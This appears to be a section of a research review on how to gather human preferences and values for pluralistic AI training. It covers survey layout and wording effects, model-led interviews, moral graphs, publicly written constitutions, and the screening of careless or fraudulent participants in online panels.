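People's reasons are better evidence of what they thought of an answer than of which features of the text influenced them. PRISM participants rated how much each quality had mattered and how well the answer did on it. These two ratings had a standardised association of 0.55, while the association between how much a quality had mattered and features that Chen and colleagues measured in the text, such as length, was below 0.05. Participants gave both sets of ratings together after the conversation, so some may have fitted their reasons to the choice. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people explained choices they had never made.

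Specific requests in free text were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the requests came before the ratings. Their stated priorities among the seven qualities did not detectably predict how much weight they gave length. The automatic rules used to find these requests missed most indirect ones, such as a request for more examples, so the analysis covers only a fraction of what people wrote.

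General values are harder to interpret. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed the answers PRISM's 1,500 participants gave to a survey question about how an AI model should always behave. They coded each answer, about 40 words on average, against a list of values. Truthfulness appeared in 49 per cent of answers, and every other value in less than a quarter.

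Most of those who asked for truthfulness just used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who said more had different things in mind:

- Some wanted all sides of a question, so that they could decide for themselves.
- Others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts.
- A smaller group wanted science or fact-checking to settle the matter.
- Some wanted unpopular claims that they thought political correctness was suppressing.

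A model that gave only the expert consensus would satisfy the second group and might annoy the fourth. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture truthfulness. Their examples support the claim that the word has several meanings, but don't show how many people hold each one, and most participants never explained what they meant by it.

Participants clearly disagreed about other values. About 15 per cent mentioned how human-like a model should be, and of these, 57 per cent wanted a human-like model, 33 per cent rejected the idea and the rest had mixed views. People also attached conditions that a choice between two answers doesn't record, such as what a model should do by default and what it should do only on request.

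Coding these answers takes judgment. When a second person independently coded a tenth of them, the two coders' agreement was moderate (0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Omissions are also hard to interpret, because the 51 per cent who didn't mention truthfulness may take it for granted.

Developers could code people's explanations of individual choices, including those in Community Alignment, in the same way. In the father's case, the organisers might code one reason as "his right to decide" and the other as "his safety", and give the reward model each code as context. They should also keep the original explanations, since a later coder may see distinctions the first one missed.

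*What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026) turns written comments into ratings without coding them first. A judge writes what an answer lacks, software converts the answer and the comment into embeddings, and the similarity between the two becomes the answer's rating. This gave fewer ties and larger differences than ordinary ratings. However, similarity scores with many decimal places rarely tie, so fewer ties don't show that the scores reflect people's preferences more accurately. Another problem for pluralistic data is that reducing the comment to one number discards the reason for the judgment.

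### Order, wording and layout

Even with a fixed format, the layout of the form can change the answers. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked 917 Americans to label tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither, and randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. In each layout, three people labelled each of 3,000 tweets. The researchers then trained a separate copy of BERT, a small language model, on each layout's labels and tested each copy on other tweets, using labels from all five layouts.

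| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model's accuracy on offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% |

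(Accuracy here is the average of the model's accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets.)

The layout affected the trained models' predictions as well as the labels. On offensive language, the models trained on labels from the last four layouts agreed closely with one another, at 0.86 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed less with the model trained on single-screen labels, at 0.68 to 0.75. No layout proved best, and Kern and colleagues can't say why the single screen produced fewer labels. People may have stopped after ticking one box, or seeing both labels together may have made them distinguish between them more sharply.

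The study was about tweets, so its percentages don't apply to preferences between chatbot answers. But the same question applies to a form that puts seven quality ratings on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that single screens are the most common design because they need fewer clicks.

The order of the answers seems to matter less, at least to people. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators chose the second answer more often than the first, by 5.1 percentage points, possibly because stronger models had written more of the second answers. If position caused the whole difference, annotators would choose the second of two equally good answers about 52.6 per cent of the time. *PARIKSHA* repeated 10 per cent of its comparisons with the answers swapped, and human judgments were over 90 per cent consistent on average. The order of survey questions also had little effect in PRISM, where moving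 a quality up or down the randomised list changed its average importance rating by at most 1.4 points out of 100.

An item can also affect how annotators judge the ones that follow. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an annotator who reported giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of very subjective texts. This is one person's impression, but showing each participant the prompts in a different random order is easy and keeps such effects from always falling on the same prompt.

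The wording of the question can change what people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of routes for a delivery vehicle in a simple game with known points. The usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" Other versions steered people towards judging the points collected along the route, or how close the driver's decisions were to the best possible ones. Changing only the question moved choices towards the intended standard, but the effect was statistically significant only in some settings. Teaching people the standard beforehand had a clearer effect in the same game.

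The researchers want people to express their goals in the way the training algorithm assumes, without changing the goals themselves. This is easy to check in a game where the points are known. In elderly care, people disagree partly about which standard to use, so teaching everyone to judge by the father's safety would remove the disagreement the project is meant to record.

For the father's case, the organisers could ask "Which answer would you rather the daughter received?" and offer a strength scale with separate options for "no difference", "both unacceptable" and "can't tell". They should randomise the order of the answers and record it. They could also avoid labels such as "first" and "left", and ask for the participant's confidence and reasoning with each choice, as in the survey in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025).

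Kern and colleagues recommend varying the layout somewhat, because data collected with a single layout carry that layout's distortions. If 300 people in each country saw one layout and 300 saw another, a comparison of the two layouts on a prompt that everyone judged would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. This would detect a layout effect large enough to be mistaken for a difference of opinion between the countries, but not an effect of 2 or 3 points.

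## Asking for values and principles through interviews and public consultation

A written reason explains one choice, so organisers who want to know what a participant would prefer in other cases can ask for the rule or value behind that choice. In the father's case, someone might say that children should never move a parent against his will. A developer could apply that rule to thousands of prompts that nobody has judged, provided the participant would actually follow it when comparing answers.

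Researchers have collected such rules mainly by having a chatbot interview people or by running public consultations.

### Interviews in which a model writes the questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested whether a language model could find out what people want by questioning them. They call the approach generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 reads the conversation so far and writes the next question, in one of three forms:

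- a concrete case to judge, such as whether it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread from a large corporation that wouldn't notice the loss;
- a yes-or-no question, such as whether it is ethical to steal bread for a starving child;
- an open question, such as how hunger or poverty affects the ethics of stealing bread.

The study covered three subjects: stealing bread, which online articles a person would like to read, and which strings of text look like email addresses. It had 388 participants, with 19 to 31 for each combination of subject and method. After a five-minute interview, participants judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used the transcript to estimate the probability that they would say yes to each. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The researchers also measured how quickly the score rose during the interview.

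A comparison group spent up to five minutes writing a paragraph about their preferences instead of being interviewed. For preferences about articles, two more groups labelled existing news stories. The software picked stories at random for one group, and for the other it picked from 15 clusters of similar stories in turn.

In all three subjects, GPT-4 guessed better after an interview than with no information about the person, although for email addresses only asking about concrete cases made a statistically significant difference. By the researchers' count, interviews beat the written paragraph in 6 of 10 comparisons of final scores and in 7 of 10 that also took speed into account. Yes-or-no questions beat it in every subject, but the groups were too small to establish this for stealing bread. For articles, open questions did significantly better than labelling stories. Participants found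 the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so.

People overestimated how much their own paragraphs covered. Those who wrote about articles rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 on average, but only 3.9 after seeing the test cases. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

An interviewer can change the preferences it is supposed to discover. Li and colleagues compared the later judgments of interviewed participants with those of people who had written a paragraph, and found no sign of a shift. This is mildly reassuring, but for any one case about bread they compared about 91 interviewed people with 30 others, so the difference had a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Shifts in opposite directions would also cancel out in the totals, and a five-minute chat with a model from 2023 may influence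 people less than a longer one with a newer model.

The organisers of the invented project could test this by interviewing a random half of participants before their 20 judgments and the other half afterwards. Comparing the two halves across both countries, on a prompt that everyone judged, would give a margin of error of about 6 points.

### From a conversation to a moral graph

GATE keeps each person's answers separate, so a transcript could help a model answer for that person, much like a value profile (a short text describing the values behind someone's judgments). Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, wanted to combine many people's values into one guide for training. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for their own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion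 with a close friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second check reflects a value.

Their method has five steps:

1. A participant picks a prompt, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and tells a GPT-4 chatbot what a model should consider when answering.
2. The chatbot asks what the participant pays attention to in similar choices. If the participant offers a slogan, it asks what good the slogan protects, or for a story from the participant's life.
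3. The chatbot drafts a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant edits the card until it seems right.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which a fictional person moves from one card's value to another's in a particular situation. Participants read three stories and say whether each person became wiser.
5. If a majority says yes, the software draws an arrow from the first card to the second for that situation.

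The cards and arrows form a moral graph. The researchers rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm originally designed for web pages. If some participants consider value A wiser than B, and others consider D wiser than A, the votes for A also raise D's score.

In the father's case, one card might be about his right to decide and another about his safety. Participants might judge that a third card, about helping him understand the risks he takes, is wiser than both. That card would then rank highest, even if the people who wrote the first two still disagreed about whether he should stay at home.

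#### What the trial found

For the trial, the researchers recruited 500 Americans to match the population on age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97 per cent ended up with a card. After the researchers merged duplicates, the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented. The same share thought their card's position was fair after seeing one neighbouring card that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. The method also scored higher on such questions than two consultations with similar samples on Polis, an online voting platform. These results are evidence that people liked the process, but they don't show that the cards predict which answers people would choose.

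The researchers also wanted to let expertise emerge without appointing experts. They found 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in about 13 of them (22 per cent). It rose to the top of the PageRank results as the researchers added more participants' votes, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The example is encouraging but covers only one value on one subject.

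Participants picked cards written for their own prompt about as often as cards written for other prompts (38.2 and 38.3 per cent of the time). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that values carry over to new situations. Cards vague enough to suit almost any situation would also produce this result, although the researchers had intended the cards to be specific.

The method is more open than GATE to the objection that it leads participants, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A yes vote may therefore reflect how convincing the story was. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how far a good story could sway people. A simple test would be to give half the readers a story in which the value changes in the opposite direction. If majorities approved of both changes, the votes would depend more on the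 writing than on the values.

A moral graph is also not an obvious fit for pluralistic training. When the researchers could find no value that reconciled two others, which happened about 4 per cent of the time, they left the conflict out of the graph. Someone collecting data on disagreement would want to keep those conflicts, along with the votes of people who rejected an arrow that the majority accepted. The paper suggests ways to train a model on the graph but leaves the training to later work.

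### A constitution written by the public

Constitutional AI is a training method from Anthropic in which a language model picks whichever of two answers better follows a written principle, and developers train on its choices. Anthropic's employees had chosen the principles for its Claude models. In 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs public consultations on AI, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the process and the resulting model.

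The 1,002 participants were broadly representative of American adults by age, gender, income and region. But according to Anthropic's earlier blog post about the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, people could join only if they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. In pilots without this filter, many statements were confused or off topic. The filter reduced this problem, but it also meant that the statements represented only people with some interest in AI.

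Participants used Polis to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and demands that training couldn't meet, such as reporting crimes. This left 275 statements.

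#### How a statement became a principle

The software sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted, with about two-thirds in the larger group. It then gave each statement a score called group-aware consensus:

GAC = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

A statement with 86 per cent support in both groups scores 0.74. A statement with 95 per cent support in the larger group and 50 per cent in the smaller scores only 0.48, although about 80 per cent of all participants support it. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723.

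They then merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence (2026)* objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, because the score lets either group block a principle that the other supports. But small minorities have no such protection unless the software identifies them as a group. Suppose 6 per cent of participants, all in the smaller group, reject a statement that everyone else supports. They make up about 18 per cent of that group, so the statement scores 0.82 and enters the constitution.

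A group also cannot add a principle that the other group rejects. Participants voted on one statement that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences, and another that it should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Anthropic reports leaving both out of the constitution because the two groups disagreed about them. This makes sense for a single constitution, but a pluralistic model would need both statements and a record of who supported each. The researchers published the anonymised votes, so other developers can recover these disagreements.

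The scores are also less precise than a cut-off of 0.723 suggests. Even if all the votes were on the 275 remaining statements, each statement would have averaged about 139 votes, about 46 of them from the smaller group. Agreement of 85 per cent among 46 people has a margin of error of about 10 points.

#### The trained model

The researchers trained two small Claude models that differed only in their constitution. They tested both on knowledge and mathematics, and had people compare them in conversation. The last two rows of the table give Elo scores, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of comparisons.

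| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The difference in harmlessness is barely statistically significant, with a win rate of about 53 per cent. Its direction is uncertain because the score is "harmlessness" in the paper's text but "harmfulness" in its table. Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant difference.

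The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard bias test. But training on principles that Americans chose made its answers to opinion polls 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to the distribution of Americans' answers, across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, in keeping with the public's principles about impartiality.

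The researchers acknowledge that none of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution. They also used the same training prompts for both models, and some of the public's principles may have had little relevance to those prompts.

The researchers regard the high agreement as a sign of common ground, but some of the agreement probably comes from vague wording. One principle in the public constitution is to choose the response with "the most good qualities", which nobody would oppose and which doesn't help choose between visiting carers and a residential home. Huang and colleagues concede that people can agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it, and they suggest also asking participants to judge particular cases.

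### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise that started from particular cases. The company wanted to compare people's views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It recruited over 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All had to read English, but they could write their explanations in their own language.

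Without reading the Model Spec, participants each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the right behaviour is a matter of opinion. Each prompt came with four candidate answers, three written to reflect different realistic opinions and one from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the answers and explained their ranking. They also scored prepared criteria for a good answer and wrote their own criteria. OpenAI has published the dataset.

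The researchers had a reasoning model rank the same four answers to each prompt according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with GPT-5 Thinking's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure doesn't show that most people were satisfied every time. If the model had always sided with the majority, an average of one participant in five would have been in the minority each time, and only individual records could show whether they were the same people.

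#### From rankings to changes in the rules

The researchers drafted changes to the Model Spec in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that brought the automatic rankings closer to people's. In the second, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed. For one conversation, for example, the researcher saw that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But reading all the responses by hand would be impractical with many more participants.

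OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others, and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. Reviewers considered risks that participants had no reason to think about when judging one conversation, such as the use of a permissive rule for mass political manipulation. Such risks are a reasonable argument for not following the rankings automatically. But the review also let the company decide which public preferences counted, and OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

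The exercise focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. The dataset may be more useful for pluralistic training than the revised rules, because it contains rankings and reasons on contested prompts. OpenAI says future work could define several sets of defaults for different perspectives.

### Whether principles predict choices

As PRISM and the rule about email addresses showed, people don't always choose as their stated principles suggest.

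*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction, from choices to principles. It uses Inverse Constitutional AI, an existing method in which a language model reads people's choices and proposes principles that would explain them. For each comparison, a model then records which answer each principle favours, or that the principle doesn't apply. Either a model or a fixed rule combines the principles to predict unseen choices.

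The researchers used comparisons from PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena and tried six sets of models. They also tested a refined version of the method that discards weak principles early and rewrites borderline ones. The table shows what percentage of unseen choices each way of combining the principles predicted correctly. Guessing would get 50 per cent.

| How the principles were combined | Original method | Refined method |
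|---|---|---|
| A language model reads them all and decides | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Each applicable principle gets one vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate applicable principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |

People also disagree with one another, which limits how high the 65 per cent figure could be. If every pair of answers split people 77 to 23, which would fit the annotator agreement that Pitis and colleagues cite, no single set of principles could predict more than 77 per cent of choices. If these datasets are similar, the principles miss some predictable choices, but much of the remaining error comes from applying one constitution to people who want different things.

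The prediction also depends on how the principles are combined. Suppose that, in the father's case, "respects his wishes" and "gives practical steps" favour visiting carers, while "reduces the risk of another fall" favours a residential home. Carers win if each principle gets one vote, but the residential home wins if the principle about falls has the best record and is the only one counted. With the original method's principles, a language model and a simple vote made the same prediction only 73 per cent of the time, and refinement raised this to 78 per cent.

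Different models can interpret even a single principle differently. When two models both rated a principle as relevant, they matched on which answer it favoured about 73 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for repeated runs of one model. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a constitution should be evaluated together with the model or rule that applies it. Collective Constitutional AI also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, so the public chose the principles but not their order of priority.

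This study doesn't directly test whether people follow the principles they state, because a model inferred the principles from their choices. To test this, the organisers of the invented project could ask each participant for a rule about caring for parents, set aside 5 of that person's 20 judgments, and have a model predict them in three ways: without a rule, with the participant's own rule, and with a rule from someone else in the same country. The 6,000 judgments would give each accuracy figure a margin of error of about 1.7 points, if two judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.2. If people's own rules predicted their choices no better than someone else's, the rules would give the model no additional information about them as individuals.

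Stating a rule first might also make people stick to it when they judge the answers, so half the participants should state their rule afterward. Running the predictions with two models would show how much the result depends on how the model interprets the rule.

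## Careless and fraudulent participants in online pools

Comparisons, ratings and interviews all depend on participants who read the material and describe themselves truthfully. In an online opt-in pool, some people may click without reading, take the same study under several accounts, or claim a background they don't have.

Online pools encourage careless and fraudulent responses by paying members a small reward for each survey they finish. Pew Research Center points out that people who want to earn the most have a reason to finish as many surveys as they can, as fast as they can. Random panels attract few such people because nobody can volunteer for them.

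In *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) asked participants how many surveys they had taken in the past week. The median was 13.5 on Prolific, 15 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), 40 on CloudResearch, which filters MTurk's workers, and 2 among students who took part for course credit. Taking many surveys doesn't prove carelessness, and the researchers had limited the three paid samples to people with at least 100 past surveys.

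Organisers often can't tell where their participants come from. According to Quantic Foundry (2025), a market-research company, panel owners auction access to their members on exchanges, and the final buyer is often three or four steps away from the people who answer the survey. Keen survey takers also join several panels, so organisers who buy from two vendors may pay the same person twice.

When a study recruits a particular kind of person, others may falsely claim to qualify. Douglas and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the participants misreported being colour-blind. Suppose the invented project recruits carers, who make up a tenth of a pool, and 5 per cent of the other members falsely say they are carers. Of 1,000 members, 100 real carers and 45 false ones would qualify, so 31 per cent of those who qualified would be false carers. The rarer the group, the larger this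 fraction becomes. Organisers can make lying harder by asking about caring among a dozen other questions, before members know which answer qualifies them for the paid study.

### How false members distort a minority's answers

Suppose that 90 real members of a minority choose answer A 20 per cent of the time, and 30 false members choose at random. The real members choose A 18 times and the false ones 15 times. That makes 33 choices out of 120, or 27.5 per cent. In general, if ε is the fraction of participants who are false,

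observed share = (1 − ε) × true share + ε × share among false answers

Here ε is 0.25, so the observed share is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 27.5 per cent. Among all 600 participants in one country, the same 30 people would make ε only 0.05, and a true share of 20 per cent would appear as 21.5 per cent. False participants therefore do much more harm when they all claim to belong to one small group. Weighting the group to its census share doesn't help, because real and false members get the same weight. Recruiting more people doesn't help either if the same fraction of them are false.

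Random answers move every group's recorded share towards 50 per cent. If another group with the same ε actually chose A 80 per cent of the time, its recorded share would be 72.5 per cent, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 60 points to 45. A model trained on these records would underestimate how much the groups differ.

False answers often aren't random, however. A 2020 Pew Research Center study estimated that 4 to 7 per cent of participants in opt-in polls were bogus, and found that they tended to pick positive answers, which can make a rare opinion look common. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes an opt-in poll in which one in five young Americans appeared to think the Holocaust was a myth. UnHerd reported that Pew put the real figure closer to 3 per cent. By the mixture formula, bogus participants could raise the figure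 from 3 to 20 per cent if they made up 17.5 per cent of the sample and all agreed with the statement. If they answered at random, they would have to make up 36 per cent.

Organisers can't subtract the false answers, because they would need to know both ε and how the false members chose. Even if they knew ε was 0.25, a recorded share of 27.5 per cent could come from a true share anywhere between 3 and 37 per cent. Estimates of ε also vary widely. Quantic Foundry's blog cites a study of four large panels with an average fraud rate of 29 per cent, although a company blog is weak evidence for the exact figure.

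### Pew's test of three screening methods

Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three ways of removing false participants. Pew surveyed 11,114 American adults from an opt-in marketplace in November 2024 and let everyone finish so that Mercer could work out how each method would have changed the results.

- Trap questions asked about things that almost nobody has done. They included using an invented social network called Fizzypress, receiving payments from a government agency that closed in 1920, visiting the International Space Station and serving on a Polar-class icebreaker. One "yes" was enough to fail.
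- Prescreening used a CloudResearch system that asks a few test questions before the survey and inspects the person's device, browser and location.
- Voter-file matching kept only people who gave a name and address that Pew could find in a commercial database of registered voters.

Since nobody knew which participants were false, Mercer compared three signs of poor data before and after applying each method, reweighting the remaining sample to match the population each time. The first sign was answering "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions, many of them about uncommon things. The second was an irrelevant or nonsensical reply to an open question, such as "Pizza" as a message to politicians. The third was an order effect, the number of percentage points an option gains when it is listed first.

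| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants removed | – | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said "yes" to 10 or more questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Average order effect, all adults | 7 points | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Average order effect, ages 18–29 | 11 points | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Average order effect, Hispanic adults | 12 points | 5 | 6 | 16 |

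Matching participants to voter records slightly increased error overall because it removed mostly good participants. About half of the sample declined to give a name and address, and these people answered more carefully than those who agreed. Only 3 per cent of them said "yes" to 10 or more questions, compared with 12 per cent of those who gave their details. The rate was also 12 per cent among people whose details matched, so the database search itself seems to have caught very little of this behaviour. Some false participants supplied details that matched, possibly someone else's. Matching also excludes honest people who aren't registered to vote.

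Prescreening removed far more people than the traps did but improved the data about as much, which suggests that it rejected many honest participants too. A bad written answer was the most common reason for failing, so prescreening may put people who write little or find writing hard at a disadvantage.

None of the methods solved the problem. The traps cut the average order effect by a little more than half. If the traps removed half of the 30 false members in the earlier example and no real ones, the recorded share for A would fall from 27.5 to 24.3 per cent, still above the true share of 20 per cent.

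#### Why young and Hispanic samples suffer most

Pew Research Center compared opt-in samples with reliable benchmarks in 2023 and found that errors were nearly twice as large for young and Hispanic adults as for adults in general. Bogus participants often claim to belong to these groups, which may help them qualify for more surveys because researchers want to hear from these groups. Surveys also often ask about Hispanic ethnicity with a yes-or-no question, so people who answer "yes" to everything are recorded as Hispanic.

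The 2026 test showed the same pattern. The traps flagged self-described Hispanic participants 22 percentage points more often than white ones, and prescreening flagged them 19 points more often. Mercer warns against concluding that young or Hispanic people are careless, since many of those flagged probably belong to neither group. In pluralistic data, the groups whose preferences are hardest to measure may therefore also contain the most false answers.

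#### When cleaning makes an estimate worse

Before screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris each had 48 per cent of the sample's reported vote in the 2024 presidential election, 2 points below Trump's actual share. Harris led by 3 points with the traps, by 6 with prescreening and by 7 with matching. Her supporters were over-represented among the genuine participants, but most false participants claimed to have voted for Trump, so the two errors nearly cancelled out before screening.

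These false answers weren't random either, because the order of the candidates made no difference to them. Mercer suggests that such participants pick whoever won. In earlier Pew samples, people who said "yes" to almost everything claimed to have voted for Joe Biden in 2020 by margins of 34 to 51 points. Removing false participants may therefore reveal a bias among the real volunteers, which organisers would have to correct through better recruitment or weighting.

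### Comparing platforms

Douglas and colleagues compared four paid services with a pool of psychology students. They counted a participant as high-quality if the person:

- failed no more than one of five attention checks;
- had a worker ID, internet address and location that nobody else in the sample shared;
- took at least 3 minutes;
- left the comment box blank or wrote something meaningful in it;
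- didn't say at the end that their own answers were poor.

| Source | High-quality participants | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 68% | $1.90 |
| CloudResearch | 62% | $2.00 |
| Qualtrics | 53% | $8.17 |
| Students | 53% | Course credit |
| MTurk | 26% | $4.36 |

The researchers had no ties to the companies, which matters because the companies have argued over such rankings. CloudResearch's team objected that researchers linked to Prolific had switched off many of CloudResearch's filters in an early comparison. The standard in the table is harsh in places, because it penalizes honest participants who share a location and participants who admit they were distracted. The samples also differed in other ways, including average age, which was 64 on Qualtrics and 37 on Prolific.

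Later evidence makes MTurk look worse. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one statement should disagree with the other, and they tended to do so for most pairs on Prolific and on Connect, CloudResearch's newer service. In over 96 per cent of pairs on MTurk, people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite. Careless participants often repeat one option or alternate between neighbouring ones, so they give similar answers to opposite statements. Kay found that 43 to 48 per cent of individual MTurk participants tended to answer opposite statements similarly, compared with 1 per cent on Connect and none on Prolific.

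The newest comparison is *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific. The researchers recruited 5,200 people through 10 platforms. Data quality was highest from companies that run their own pools, lower from hybrid networks, and lowest from marketplaces that combine many suppliers. The companies with their own pools charged more, but cost the least per participant who met the quality standard.

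Prolific runs its own pool, so this ranking suits its business. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific also funded the study and employs two of its authors. Still, the result fits the independent one from 2023, when Prolific did better than Qualtrics, which finds participants through other platforms. Buying from a company with its own pool is reasonable for the invented project, but organisers should also test their sample, since quality on a platform can change within a few years.

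### What the usual checks catch and whom they remove

An attention check tells participants what to answer, for example "select strongly agree". It catches people who don't read the questions, but careless people often notice such an obvious instruction. On MTurk, 94 per cent of Douglas and colleagues' participants followed the instruction, but only 26 per cent met the wider standard. People can fail other checks by overthinking them. One person, asked about the statement "All my friends are aliens", replied that we're all aliens if there's other life in the universe. Pew's traps avoid some of these problems by asking about simple facts, but a retired railway worker might still confuse the defunct agency with the one that pays his pension.

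A rule that allows one failed check removes far fewer honest people than a rule that allows none. If an honest person has a 3 per cent chance of failing each of five checks, the strict rule removes 14 per cent of honest people and the milder one fewer than 1 per cent. For honest people working in a second language, the chance of failing each check might be 10 per cent. The strict rule would then remove 41 per cent of them and the milder one 8 per cent, so a strict rule could remove more honest members of a minority group than careless or fraudulent ones.

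Speed checks identify people who answer faster than anyone can read. A typical pair of PRISM answers takes about half a minute to read, so someone who chooses in under 10 seconds is unlikely to have read both. But a half-minute cutoff would wrongly remove fast readers and people who recognise an argument from its first sentence. Mercer reports that speed checks miss most false participants, and anyone can pass them by leaving the page open.

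Identity checks are better at finding repeat participants. Prolific uses an outside service to confirm that each member is a unique, real person. Survey software can also compare internet addresses, locations and device "fingerprints", which identify a machine even after its owner clears the browser. But a daughter and her brother who share their father's computer would look like one person, and researchers studying family care might want both. Survey Data Quality Lab, a site where researchers compare platforms, treats a shared location as suspicious only from the fifth response there. Proof of identity can't show that someone is a carer or has read the answers. Demanding personal details may also drive away careful people who value their privacy, as in Pew's test.

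Lists of approved participants rely on past behaviour. Many researchers admit only people whose earlier work has a high approval rate, but *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research* found that the rate didn't predict data quality. Academic researchers usually have to pay everyone who finishes, as *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* explains, so poor work rarely lowers a person's approval rate. In Kay's study, requiring more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95 per cent didn't solve MTurk's problem. Such rules also shut out newcomers, who may be more like the general public than people who take 40 surveys a week.

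Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Mission Possible* that researchers make their own list of participants by recruiting broadly for a short first study, then inviting back only those who gave good data. The invented project could use its background questionnaire as the first study. Participants would not yet have judged any answers about elderly care, so the organisers couldn't select them directly for their views on it. The organisers should still compare pass rates between groups, because a group that fails more often may contain more people who falsely claim to belong to it, or may find the checks harder.

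### Why a preference has no answer key

When people label photographs, organisers can mix in some images whose correct labels they already know. Participants find these known-answer items, or "golden questions", harder to spot than an instruction to pick a certain option. Golden questions are much harder to write for preferences, because a question such as whether a father who falls should have visiting carers or move to a residential home has no correct answer.

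In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this difficulty and look for pairs with an almost certain answer by selecting the comparisons where a reward model's confidence is highest. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model's predictions matched the recorded human choice for over 90 per cent of the comparisons in the top tenth by confidence.

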